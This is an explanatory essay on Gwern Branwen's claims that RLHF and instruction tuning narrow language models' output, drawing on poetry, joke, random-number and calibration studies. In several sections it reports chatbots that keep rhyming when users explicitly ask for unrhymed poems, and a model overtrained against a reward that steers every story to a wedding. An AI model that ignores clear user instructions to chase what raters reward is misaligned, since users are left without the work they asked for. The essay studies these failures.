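# Gwern on RLHF, mode collapse and lost creativity in tuned language models

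## What Gwern argued and predicted from 2022 to 2024

Between 2022 and 2024, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that the training that turns a language model into a chatbot makes its writing uniform and hides how well the underlying model can write. Gwern also predicted that AI companies would keep training their models this way, so readers would still not see that ability.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced Gwern as a pseudonymous researcher and writer who was among the first to foresee the rise of large language models (Branwen, *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, August 2024). Gwern's views on machine writing carried weight because of earlier experiments that used OpenAI's then-new GPT-3 model to write poems, parodies and dialogue (Branwen 2020). Literary Hub's *From Hemingway-inspired fan fiction to pun-filled poems* pointed literary readers to those experiments.

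Nearly all of those samples came from the raw model, with no further training. Gwern selected them, finding about one completion in five worth showing, and sometimes one in three. With the older GPT-2, Gwern had to read 50 to 100 poems to find each good one. Gwern later used the 2020 samples to judge what chatbots had lost.

### From base model to chatbot

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. It processes text as tokens, which are usually word fragments and do not show how a word sounds. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens; raising it gives unlikely tokens a better chance.

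A tuned model is a base model that has been trained further, by any method, to follow instructions or chat. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example answers and the model learns to reproduce them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, has more steps. In the version OpenAI described in 2022, a team of 40 contractors wrote example answers for a round of supervised fine-tuning, then compared answers that the models had produced. OpenAI used those comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The language model then wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm made the language model more likely to produce answers that scored well.

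A reward model only approximates human judgment, so a language model trained too hard against it can start to produce absurd text. OpenAI once overtrained a model against a score for positive sentiment, and the model steered every story to a wedding party, however the story began. RLHF therefore usually includes a KL penalty, which penalises the tuned model for moving its probabilities away from those of the starting model.

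Gwern's argument rests on comparisons among a handful of OpenAI models.

| Model | Year | Training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | 2020 | Base model, the original GPT-3 |
| code-davinci-002 | 2022 | Base model of the later GPT-3.5 family |
| text-davinci-002 | 2022 | Supervised fine-tuning, though outsiders at first took it for an RLHF model |
| text-davinci-003 | 2022 | RLHF, on the GPT-3.5 family |
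| ChatGPT | 2022 | RLHF, for conversation |
| GPT-4-base | 2023 | Base model behind GPT-4, open only to selected outsiders |

### One writer in place of many

Gwern worked out the mechanism in forum comments from late 2022 onwards. It starts with the base model, which is trained on text by an enormous number of writers. The next word depends on who is writing, so to predict well, the model has to use the opening lines to narrow down what sort of writer produced them. Until the lines make that clear, it spreads its probabilities over the continuations that different writers would give.

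RLHF removes the model's need to guess who is writing. The same reward model scores every answer, and Gwern described it as the ratings of all the crowdworkers ground down to their lowest common denominator. In effect, each prompt now begins with an invisible label naming the same agent as the writer of the answer. Gwern wrote that "the mask becomes the face", because a model that only practises being that agent gains nothing by keeping the others available.

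RLHF adds to the problem because the reward model scores each answer separately. A model can tell every user the same knock-knock joke without penalty, since it gets no extra reward for a new one. It could learn to avoid repeating itself within one conversation if the reward model sees the whole transcript, but the standard set-up doesn't compare answers across conversations. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, made much the same point in the discussion. He noted that the score depends on the prompt and the answer, while people's real preferences also depend on the model's other answers. Christiano did not think the problem was conceptually hard, but he expected the standard method to need far more ratings before a model learned to vary its answers sensibly.

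The outcome is mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few typical ones. Gwern's standing page, *Generative AI mode collapse*, applies the complaint to more than style. If the tuned model puts nearly all its probability on one continuation, raising the temperature changes little, and a user who wants twenty different attempts at a hard problem gets the same attempt twenty times. Social scientists who want a model to stand in for a varied population get the answers of only one respondent. Gwern added that mode collapse spreads to other models because their developers train them on text that ChatGPT wrote.

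The single-agent account also applies to calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a model states or assigns match how often it is right. A base model that hasn't narrowed down which writer it is imitating will spread its probability over the possible writers' differing opinions. If a model always imitates one opinionated writer, it assigns probabilities with that writer's confidence. Gwern exempted randomness that doesn't depend on the writer. A tuned model might still produce a fair spread of random numbers when imitating the output of a Python program, because Python behaves the same way whoever runs it.

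Gwern argued that if tuning blends all the raters into one, developers could keep them distinct by putting an identifying number for each rater before that rater's judgments. Gwern illustrated this with a puzzle from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy about what a human labeller should write when the prompt asks for a random number from 1 to 10. Suppose a hundred raters each roll a die and record the result. A model trained without rater labels may settle on one safe number. A model trained with them learns that the answer varies from rater to rater, so when somebody asks for the answer of an invented "Rater #101", it has no memorised answer and has to spread its guess across the possible numbers. Asking for Rater #102's answer gives a second number. The same method would let a company choose a reliable persona for research and another for fiction. Gwern reported no trial of this proposal,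 which assumes that a model would generalise from real raters to invented ones.

### How a mild preference becomes a near-certainty

The standard mathematics of RLHF gives the argument some numbers. Training tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. For any one prompt, setting the derivative to zero while keeping the probabilities summed to one gives an exact solution:

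tuned probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose 30% of the poems a base model writes for some prompt rhyme, and the reward model scores rhyming poems one point above unrhymed ones, all else equal. With β at 0.25, the formula multiplies the odds of rhyme by exp(4), or about 54.6. The odds rise from 0.30/0.70, roughly 0.43, to about 23.4, so about 96% of the tuned model's poems rhyme. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs, falls from 0.88 to 0.25 bits for the choice between rhyme and no rhyme. This can happen even if nobody dislikes unrhymed poems. With a stronger penalty, β at 1, the same preference would produce only 54% rhyme.

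The example is simplified, since OpenAI's starting model for RLHF had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. But it shows a weakness in the verbal argument. Answers with equal scores keep their original proportions, so the KL penalty in effect rewards preserving the starting model's variety. At β of 0.25, a joke that scores 0.1 above its rivals becomes only about 1.5 times as likely relative to each of them. A joke with so small an advantage can displace the rest only if β is tiny or training departs from the exact solution. Gwern partly conceded this when he said that the model would copy even the reward model's quirks given "enough training and lowered KL constraint".

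The formula also leaves 4% of the poems unrhymed. It never reduces the probability of an output the base model could produce to zero, which gives some support to the idea that tuning hides abilities rather than erasing them. But real training only approximates the formula, and an unlikely output is not much use to someone who cannot prompt the model to produce it.

Christiano suggested instead that tuning might mostly teach a model to stick with the outputs that were already most likely under the base model, much like lowering the temperature. The two explanations can imply different results. If this sharpening acted on whole kinds of poem, raising each kind's probability to the fourth power and rescaling would reduce rhyming poems from 30% to about 3%. Sharpening actually acts on tokens, so real cases are messier. Collapse onto something the base model rarely wrote therefore looks more like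 an effect of a reward, while collapse onto the base model's most likely output is consistent with either explanation.

### The forecast

Gwern Branwen aimed the forecast at people who judge machine writing by ChatGPT. In *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, Gwern agreed with them that chatbot prose is awful, but blamed OpenAI's training, which had made the model dull through mode collapse and deliberate tuning for commerce and public relations. Gwern therefore thought that writers who were reassured by the dullness were judging by the wrong model.

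Gwern observed that translators and illustrators already feared replacement, while novelists mostly did not. Part of the reason might be that translation and image models had no real equivalent of RLHF. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and run from 2022, had shown illustrators what such models could do. Gwern thought that GPT-4-base and its successors "may be able to" show writers the same, but predicted that "they never will because they will remain RLHFed."

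Gwern qualifies the "never" in the next paragraph by asking whether unused ability will build up until somebody releases a new open base model, perhaps with a new sampling method that searches for novelty, and all at once "high-end writing will have its Stable-Diffusion moment". Gwern's forecast in the two passages is that writers are safe from the strongest models as long as the public gets only tuned versions, but that an untuned release might suddenly end that safety. A tuned model displacing good writers would be clear evidence against this forecast, but an open base model doing so would fit it.

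Gwern attached no probability or deadline to any of this, and did not say how many writers would have to lose work, or to prose of what quality, for "never" to be wrong. The essay is undated on Gwern's site, but Gwern's *‘AI mode collapse’ directory* lists it under 2023. Some of its present wording may be later, because Gwern sometimes updates pages in place. The directory lists *Generative AI mode collapse* under 2022, for example, although that page discusses Claude-3, a model family that Anthropic released in 2024. The forecast essay's jibes at em dashes and at the "it's not X but Y" construction sound more like complaints about later chatbots.

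Posts on Twitter (now X) show that Gwern Branwen held some related views by March 2023, though they contain no dated forecast about creative writing. On 10 March, Gwern remarked that machine poetry had in some ways become worse, and the next day ranked the -002 generation above text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT for verse because it lacked their "saccharine vagueness". On 14 March, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Gwern wrote that tuning by reinforcement learning adds little new capability. On 27 March, Gwern acknowledged a difficulty for the whole argument. Anyone could compare the tuned GPT-3 models with the untuned davinci, but OpenAI offered no untuned GPT-4, so outsiders could "only dimly guess the damage".

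The forecast rests on three claims that need different kinds of evidence. Whether tuning narrows what a model writes can be tested by measuring its output before and after tuning. Whether tuning hides literary ability without destroying it is harder to test, because someone has to elicit the better writing from the base model or a tuned one. Whether developers will leave things as they are depends on companies and their customers, so Gwern could be wrong about that even if the claims about the models are correct.

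Gwern's reasoning is weakest on the claim about hidden ability. It relies on a maxim from the GPT-3 experiments, that sampling "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". It follows that a dull story from ChatGPT shows only that the underlying model can do at least that well. But Gwern concludes that the underlying model is much better, which a lower limit cannot establish without a separate estimate of how much tuning worsens the writing. The maxim also makes the claim hard to refute, since anyone who believes it can always blame the prompt for a base model's poor sample.

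*Impressions from base GPT-4* gives a user's first-hand account of writing with the model. It kept producing lines too poetic to resist, which led the text away from the user's plan, whereas GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had needed a great deal of guidance. The user withheld examples of the best lines, so other readers cannot judge them. Gwern's own 2020 samples are public, and Gwern thought they still read well beside GPT-4's, but they are one enthusiast's selections.

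### A soluble problem without a constituency

A year after the forecast, Gwern Branwen was more hopeful about fixing mode collapse. In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* (2024), he called the problem tractable and denied that it came from anything fundamental to generative models. Two companies had already made progress once they decided to care about it. Suno, which makes a song generator, had replaced its plodding rhymed lyrics with the output of a model tuned for lyrics. Midjourney, an image company, had given users controls to reduce its recognisable style, along with some personalisation that was still weak.

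These cases are hard to reconcile with "never". Suno fixed the problem with more and better tuning, and if that works for lyrics it might work for fiction, without releasing a base model. Gwern still doubted that AI companies would be motivated to try, because poets and novelists are a small market, while programming pays better and is something people in AI laboratories understand and want. Gwern wrote that ordinary people asked to rate poems prefer the mode-collapsed ones, so a company that follows its ratings has no reason to notice a loss. Researchers make this worse by treating disagreement between raters as noise. Gwern cited a well-known paper on preference training that found disagreement as high as 35% on simple summaries. The paper gave this as a reason to let language models do the judging, but Gwern thought it put in doubt the whole idea of a single human preference.

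In the essay, Gwern worried about feedback between models and their readers. If later systems learn from the output of earlier ones, a simplified taste could become a permanent caricature of human values, with morality as flat as ChatGPT's prose. Gwern did not estimate how likely this was.

Gwern could think of hardly any benchmarks that measured variety, and so proposed new ones to shame developers. Most of the suggested tests need no human judges. In a version of the telephone game, a model expands a summary into a story, summarises the story, and repeats the process until two successive stories are identical; a less collapsed model should last more rounds. In another test, models write shaggy-dog stories, which are supposed to have no point, and other models try to state the moral. The more the stated morals agree, the worse the score, because agreement suggests that the writing model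 included a lesson anyway. In a third, models finish one another's texts, and judge models try to tell the original ending from the imitations.

Gibberish would score well on variety alone, so several of the tests also use a judge model to check quality. This brings back some of the problems the benchmarks are meant to expose. Gwern acknowledged that a judge with strong enough preferences might fail to detect a story's forced turn towards uplift, or even reward it as an improvement.

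## Observation of chatbots: poems that always rhyme

To argue that tuning narrows a model, Gwern usually cited ChatGPT's poetry. When OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022, it could write long stretches of flawless couplets and quatrains, with rhymes that went beyond the stock pairs of pop lyrics. Earlier GPT-3 models could do this only a little, and unconvincingly. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, wrote on Twitter that he was unaware of any sudden improvement in rhyming. He denied that OpenAI had added rhyming dictionaries, respelled text phonetically or changed how the model splits text into tokens.

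Gwern was excited at first, but became suspicious after reading more of ChatGPT's poems. Nearly all were rhymed quatrains with very even lines and a vaguely cheerful ending. ChatGPT also did badly on wordplay it had not chosen. Gwern typed in a home-made pun about crossing the road and got six different explanations, all wrong. Another forum user objected that ChatGPT had rhymed a number of unusual words correctly, with a few odd mistakes. Gwern replied that the tester has to pick the words, for example by asking whether two given words rhyme, because a model with a free choice can stick to pairs it has learned. That is a fair point about testing, but neither of them gave a score.

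### "Write a non-rhyming poem"

Every week for about a year, Gwern typed "write a non-rhyming poem" into ChatGPT. It kept answering with rhymed quatrains or ballads, and it rhymed again when Gwern complained, even after correctly listing the words that rhymed. Gwern flagged hundreds of these failures to OpenAI. Gwern considered them failures of alignment rather than intelligence, because the request is unambiguous, unrhymed poems are plentiful in the training data, and nobody at OpenAI could have wanted this behavior.

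Another user thought the model wasn't capable enough. Chatbots of the time also failed a puzzle that requires twenty words, including exactly two doubled words and two tripled ones. They satisfied most of the conditions but missed one, though they could often spot the mistake afterwards. On this reading, "non-rhyming" was just another condition the model missed, perhaps because the word "poem" outweighed it.

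Gwern answered by giving the same prompt to davinci-002 and ChatGPT-4. The weaker model, davinci-002, was one that OpenAI offered as a replacement for the original GPT-3 and described as not trained to follow instructions. (It is not the same model as text-davinci-002, from 2022.) The prompt introduced a non-rhyming poem in free verse titled "PIZZA". The first output from davinci-002 was a clumsy unrhymed poem about tomatoes and sauce that turned into a notice about facilitators from around the world. ChatGPT-4 wrote five quatrains. The first has only a faint rhyme, "artistry" with "creativity", but all four lines of the last one rhyme.

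The trial counts against the idea that avoiding rhyme was too hard for GPT-4. But it consists of one poem from each model, and davinci-002 is not GPT-4's base model, so the two differ in much more than tuning. The pizza poem also may not be a success, because a model that rhymes poorly will often write unrhymed verse whatever the prompt asks for, and Gwern did not check whether davinci-002 could rhyme on request.

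The other user then suggested that tuning had destroyed the ability. Gwern preferred to call it hidden, because tuning changes a model only superficially and is easy to undo. A third user's experiment on GPT-4 in February 2024 gives this view some support. A direct request for an unrhymed poem failed, and so did pointing out the mistake. But when the user first asked whether a rhyming poem would be a good response to such a request, GPT-4 answered no and then wrote an unrhymed poem.

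Gwern estimated that over 2024 ChatGPT went from never passing the test to passing it nearly half the time, with setbacks between updates. A prompt that seemed to work might therefore have succeeded by chance, so Gwern wanted about ten attempts before drawing any conclusion. Gwern gave no counts for the estimate, and nobody can now repeat the early tests because OpenAI kept changing the product.

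### Raters who like rhyme, tokens that hide it

The idea that tuning turns a model into a single writer does not explain why that writer should rhyme. Gwern had a separate explanation for this. Gwern and others had tried out poetry on GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service, and some of their text presumably ended up in the comparisons that OpenAI gave its raters. Most raters were not keen readers of poetry. Anyone fluent in English can tell whether a verse rhymes, while judging an unrhymed poem takes more skill, so the raters favoured rhyme.

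The reward model learned this preference from them. Because tokens obscure how words sound, Gwern inferred that the reward model could reward only rhymes the base model had already memorised. RLHF then pushed the chatbot towards regular quatrains built on memorised rhymes, because they scored most reliably. Gwern thought a longer poem gave the model more chances to return to this safe kind of verse. The pizza poem, which rhymes more towards the end, looks like an example.

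If raters preferred rhyme, that alone could make ChatGPT rhyme too much. Tokenization could explain why it failed on other people's puns and kept to familiar rhymes, but not why it rhymed when told not to, since a writer with no ear for rhyme can easily avoid it. Gwern's answer was that the model is "afraid" of bad ratings and sticks to what it is sure of. That would explain the unwanted rhyme only if unrhymed poems scored badly even when the prompt asked for them.

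The user who had blamed the model's intelligence also wondered whether the raters had agreed that a poem must rhyme to be valid. Gwern at first thought this unlikely, because raters that incompetent should have caused more faults of the same kind. OpenAI never explained the rhyming. Gwern became less sure after a quarrel on Twitter about "delve", a word that ChatGPT overused. The replies suggested to Gwern that such words count as good style in Nigerian English, and that some of ChatGPT's oddities might be the raters' own taste. Gwern conceded that the raters might have penalised all unrhymed poetry. In that case ChatGPT was doing what its ratings rewarded, and the theory about tokens is hardly needed.

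Later work supports the narrower claim that language models have a poor grasp of sound. *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026) reports a test in which chatbots marked the rhymes in poems in seven languages. None matched rhymeTagger, a specialised program, in any language. They sometimes imposed a common rhyme scheme on a poem that had a different one, and so paired words that do not rhyme.

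However, tuned models have a much larger stock of rhymes than a reader of ChatGPT's verse would guess. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 tuned models with public weights write over 1.1 million poems. They counted only rhymes between lines at most two apart, and found that each model used between about 9,800 and 20,000 different pairs. But the most common 1% of pairs made up 31% to 50% of each model's rhymes, compared with 12% in a much smaller set of published human poems. These results don't refute Gwern on memorisation, because a model could have memorised 20,000 pairs.

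*Creating a digital poet* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in Hebrew. Over seven months of coaching through prompts, a chatbot produced coherent free verse but did not learn to use rhyme and metre consistently. If chatbots rhyme only from memory, this might be because they have seen less rhymed Hebrew verse, but the paper attributes it to the model writing word by word.

### Whitman, jokes and quatrains

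In 2023, researchers began counting how often chatbot poems rhyme. Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2023), in *Bits of Grass*, asked text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4 to imitate Walt Whitman, who did not rhyme or write in four-line stanzas. Each model wrote 300 poems from short prose summaries, and most were rhymed quatrains. The team then put 17 of Whitman's poems into GPT-4's prompt, as many as would fit, and generated 300 more. Only about 25% of these were not in the rhymed form. GPT-4 could recite several of Whitman's poems almost word for word, so unfamiliarity with his work does not explain the result.

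Sawicki and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the imitations from real Whitman. The classifiers were right on all 200 test poems for each model without examples, and on 199 of 200 for GPT-4 with them, so even the poems that had stopped rhyming did not pass as his. A smaller GPT-3 model that the team had trained further on Whitman's poems imitated him much better, and the classifier was right only 61.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Gwern cited the study as support, but regretted that it left out text-davinci-002 and Claude. The study doesn't show what a base model would have written from the same prompts, because the successful imitator had been trained on Whitman's poems. The summaries may also have made the task harder, as they described poems by William Ernest Henley and Christina Rossetti, and the team suspected that GPT-4 did worse on subjects foreign to Whitman.

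Jokes showed even more repetition. For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times in January 2023, using ten wordings and a new conversation each time. Of the 1,008 jokes they received, over 90% were the same 25. The most common, about a scarecrow who wins an award for being "outstanding in his field", came up 140 times. Gwern explained this much as he explained the rhymes, arguing that a model that can't detect the sound of a pun gets the best results by repeating jokes that people already accept.

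But ChatGPT correctly explained 23 of its 25 favourite jokes, including one that depends on "two-tired" sounding like "too tired". These jokes are old, so it may have learned the explanations with them. When Jentzsch and Kersting gave it a failed joke about a cookie at the gym, it made up a pun and explained that. Gwern later allowed that ChatGPT could explain newly written jokes "quite capably", though less reliably when they were puns. This contrasts with the six wrong answers about crossing the road. Jentzsch and Kersting suspected that the favourites came from RLHF, but had no access to the model or its training data. They also pointed out that people mostly repeat jokes they have heard.

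Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024) published the most detailed study of ChatGPT's poetry, *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*. They generated 5,760 poems in 24 forms and styles, on about 40 subjects, and compared them with roughly 3,700 poems from two American poetry organisations.

| Measure | Human poems | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanzas with four lines | 16.7% | 66.8% | 59.6% |
| Poems with at least one end rhyme | 65.0% | 90.2% | 89.5% |
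| Average share of lines that rhyme | 29% | 64% | 65% |

This supports Gwern's description of the default, which sometimes appeared even when the prompt asked for something else. One request for a limerick produced five rhymed quatrains. But Gwern's claim that ChatGPT wrote poetry in "one way & only one way" was too strong by the time of this study. GPT-4's sonnets nearly always had 14 lines, and its villanelles and sestinas were usually the right length too. In a hand-checked sample, iambic metre dominated in 74% of GPT-3.5's poems and 53% of GPT-4's. Walsh and colleagues attributed the difference to GPT-4 being better at leaving the metre out when a form did not call for it.

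### Later chatbots, and the hope for Claude

Gwern at first found that GPT-4 still slipped into couplets but, unlike its predecessor, would write other kinds of poem if prompted. In a later note, Gwern withdrew this as misplaced optimism, but could not tell whether OpenAI's updates had ruined the poetry or whether the first impression had been too generous.

Gwern also expected Anthropic's chatbot Claude to avoid the problem. Other users had already praised its verse, and Gwern thought its training explained why. Anthropic had an AI model judge answers against a list of written principles, and principles like those in a declaration of human rights include nothing against free verse. This training should therefore "leave rhyming alone" and preserve the base model's abilities. Gwern overlooked that Anthropic's published method still used human ratings to judge helpfulness.

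In *Cultural Collapse* (2025), Heuser tested this on a much larger scale, with 15,018 poems from nine models. When the prompt just asked for a poem, the models rhymed 93% to 99% of the time. When the prompt ruled out rhyme, either directly or by asking for an unrhymed form such as blank verse, they still rhymed 53% of the time on average. Human poets of the postwar period rhymed 4% of the time.

| Model or family | Poems that rhymed against instructions |
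|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 88% |
| OLMo2 | 83% |
| Claude | 50% |
| ChatGPT | 36% |
| DeepSeek | 31% |
| Llama | 25% |

A poem counted as rhymed only if at least about four in ten of its lines rhymed, so a stray couplet did not count as a failure. Claude did worse than ChatGPT, contrary to Gwern's expectation. Part of the gap may come from the blank-verse prompt, which every model except ChatGPT tended to answer with rhyme. But Heuser also gave models the first five lines of real poems to complete, without mentioning rhyme, and Claude exceeded postwar poets' use of rhyme by the widest margin of the five model families compared. Gwern had also thought that Google's Bard might pass the test reliably once it ran on Gemini, but Gemini Pro came last.

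Heuser found no sign that the training data caused the rhyming, since poems that appeared in it were not disproportionately rhymed. Heuser also compared the tuned version of Llama 3.1 with its base model, a comparison the pizza trial lacked, and concluded that tuning contributes to "idealisation", a pull towards regular and formulaic output. This is better evidence for Gwern's view than ChatGPT poems alone, however many there are, although it concerns one model and does not separate the effect of human ratings from the rest of the tuning.

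It is less clear how often the newest chatbots rhyme against instructions. The models Heuser studied are well behind those of late 2026, and Matthews and Hamilton did not check whether their million poems kept to the requested form.

### Do tuned models plan their rhymes?

Gwern thought ChatGPT had to be planning its rhymes, because it rhymed too well to be ending one line on any plausible word and then looking for a match at the end of the next. Gwern also suspected that tuned models planned more than base models. Another commenter guessed that both look ahead equally far. On this view, a base model would make the foreseen rhyme only slightly more likely, because human writers often do something else, while a tuned model would follow it closely because that earns reward. Gwern agreed that outputs alone could hardly settle the question and proposed it as a problem for interpretability research,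 which studies the computations inside a model.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found planning of this kind in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave it a first line in which a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and it wrote a second line about hunger "like a starving rabbit". Internal features associated with "rabbit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed them, the model often ended the line with "habit" instead and worded the rest of it to fit. Anthropic described this as the model thinking of rhymes in advance and writing the line to reach them. The study supports Gwern's guess that tuned models plan, but it looked at only one tuned model and didn't test whether tuned models plan more than base models.

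Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *What's the plan?*, using 23 open models, nearly all available in base and tuned versions. They measured how a model's internal activity differs between first lines ending in one rhyme sound and first lines ending in another. Adding that difference at the end of a first line made the model switch to the other rhyme in the second line. They also deleted the first line and had the model fill in the last word of the second line again. It still chose the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words of the second line must have been leading up to it.

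Base models passed these tests too, but tuned models generally scored higher, as Gwern had guessed. Tuned models also rhymed more often, and Maar and colleagues found that all their measures of planning rose with rhyming ability. But a tuned model could score higher just by making more use of the foresight its base model already had, so the other commenter may still be right.

Planning also depends on model size. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) finds that the Qwen-3 models often complete a rhyming couplet with little planning, and *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that signs of a plan at the line break grow with model size. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four small models for such a plan by replacing their activity at the line break with activity from a poem that needed a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without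 the replacement. This is consistent with the results of Maar and colleagues, who could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but could strongly steer only two of the larger ones at the line break. Since base models also plan rhymes, planning alone cannot explain why a chatbot rhymes when the user has asked it not to.

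## Measured probabilities: calibration and entropy before and after tuning

Most of the evidence about rhyme comes from finished poems. Gwern's claim about calibration is easier to check, because researchers can compare the probabilities a model gives its answers with how often those answers are correct.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives its answers a probability of 90% on the first 50 and gets 45 right, and it gives 60% on the other 50 and gets 30 right. It is perfectly calibrated. Suppose tuning then leaves every answer unchanged but raises the probabilities to 98% and 85%. The model still gets 75 questions right, but its confidence is now too high by 8 percentage points on the first 50 questions and by 25 on the other 50.

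Expected calibration error, or ECE, averages these gaps. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, and weight each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

In the example, tuning raises the ECE from 0 to 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.165. The ECE alone does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, because the formula ignores the direction of each gap.

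### GPT-4 before and after tuning

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI plotted the probability the model gave each choice (A, B, C or D) against how often that choice was correct. The base model had an ECE of 0.007. The tuned model, labelled "ppo" after the learning algorithm used in RLHF, had an ECE of 0.074, about ten times as high. The two models did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI tried, so lost knowledge probably doesn't explain the difference.

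This was the best evidence for Gwern's view in 2023, because it compared a leading model with its own base model, which outsiders could not do. However, it does not measure creativity, which can vary independently of calibration. A perfectly calibrated model could still write only quatrains, for example. The result bears on Gwern's complaint about style only if poor calibration and uniform style have the same cause.

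Tuning did not make GPT-4 less reliable in every way. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came after RLHF. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) also reports fairly good calibration on medical exam questions. GPT-4 was right on 93% of the answers to which it assigned an average probability of 96%, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at similar confidence.

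### A model whose random number was 97

Some of the best-known early measurements of mode collapse came from janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture. In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), janus asked OpenAI's models for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, but text-davinci-002 gave 97 a much higher probability than any other number. Rewording the prompt could change the most likely number, which usually had between 10% and 70% of the probability. Even when the prompt attributed the number to a fair die, text-davinci-002 gave the highest number extra probability. The probabilities became fairly even when the prompt imitated a Python session, which fits the exception Gwern made for randomness that doesn't depend on the writer.

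Raising the temperature did not restore the variety. At 1.4, text-davinci-002 gave much the same answers to the question "are bugs real?", and at 1.9 its output soon became incoherent. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, which can produce this pattern. Suppose the favourite token has a probability of 99.5%, ten sensible alternatives have 0.05% each, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens have one in a billion each. At 1.4, the model still picks the favourite about 94% of the time. At 1.9, it picks nonsense about 44% of the time and a sensible alternative only 9% of the time.

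These results also count against Christiano's suggestion that tuning works much like lowering the temperature. If it did, text-davinci-002 should have given the highest probabilities to the numbers that were most likely before tuning, but janus found almost no relation between its ranking of the numbers and davinci's. However, davinci was not the base model for text-davinci-002, which weakens this evidence.

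janus originally blamed RLHF in the title of the post, but added a correction and an apology after several people said that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that OpenAI had instead used supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and highly rated model outputs. RLHF could still have contributed indirectly, because those outputs came from earlier tuned models. If RLHF had narrowed those models, text-davinci-002 could have learned the narrowness by copying them.

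### The Conjecture test and Gwern's reply

In March 2023, a team at Conjecture repeated some of the tests with code-davinci-002, the correct base model, and the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003. Their post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports that text-davinci-003 did not show the preference for 97. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the tuned models. Two of those prompts imitated a Python session and a Unix command line, and janus had already found that a Python prompt mostly prevented the collapse. However, the team still saw no collapse after rewriting these two as questions.

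The team also retested a story in which a lawyer represents a Google chatbot. janus had noticed that text-davinci-002 kept making the narrator leave almost at once. In the team's test, davinci did this in about six of ten attempts, so tuning may not be responsible. However, they set the temperature to 0.3, which makes any model more repetitive.

To explain the result, the team argued that the KL penalty keeps an RLHF model's entropy close to that of its starting model, while supervised fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. They admitted that the mathematical limit this sets might be too loose to matter in practice. In the comments, one of them added that Anthropic had found the penalty might be irrelevant, which weakens the argument. A simpler explanation is that raters had no reason to prefer 97 to 41. Under the RLHF formula, random numbers could then stay varied while poems become uniform,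 because raters do prefer some poems to others.

Gwern remained unconvinced after spending a few hours writing waka, a form of Japanese verse, with both tuned models. Gwern got no usable poem from text-davinci-003, although its attempts didn't rhyme, while text-davinci-002 easily varied its subjects and even its form. Gwern suspected that the team was measuring the wrong thing. A chess grandmaster playing a mediocre opponent may have many equally good moves that all lead to victory. Similarly, a model might choose freely between words at every step of a story that always ends at a wedding party. If it makes 300 choices between two equally likely words, the text has 300 bits of entropy even though its ending never varies.

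Gwern therefore suggested comparing whole texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. One member of the team had already tried this with OpenAI's embeddings and given up, because the embeddings placed similar texts far apart. Gwern's objection is a good one for stories and poems, but it does not explain the random-number results, where the whole answer is a single token.

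After writing the post, the team added a note accepting the GPT-4 report as an example of RLHF lowering entropy. (A higher ECE alone does not establish lower entropy, since underconfidence also raises ECE.) They still knew of no strong argument that RLHF should cause more collapse than other fine-tuning. They were right to be cautious, given the evidence available in 2023. The tests show that a supervised model can collapse and that an RLHF model doesn't collapse on every question. Gwern judged text-davinci-003 less varied than text-davinci-002 and harder to prompt out of its habits, but this was an impression, and in the summary page *Generative AI mode collapse*, Gwern attributes the problem to both RLHF and instruction tuning.

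### Why base models are calibrated

Token probabilities are a poor measure of confidence on open-ended questions, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) instead had models answer each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence.

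The researchers ran more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, using base and tuned models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, even the small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many tuned models were poorly calibrated, and typically overconfident.

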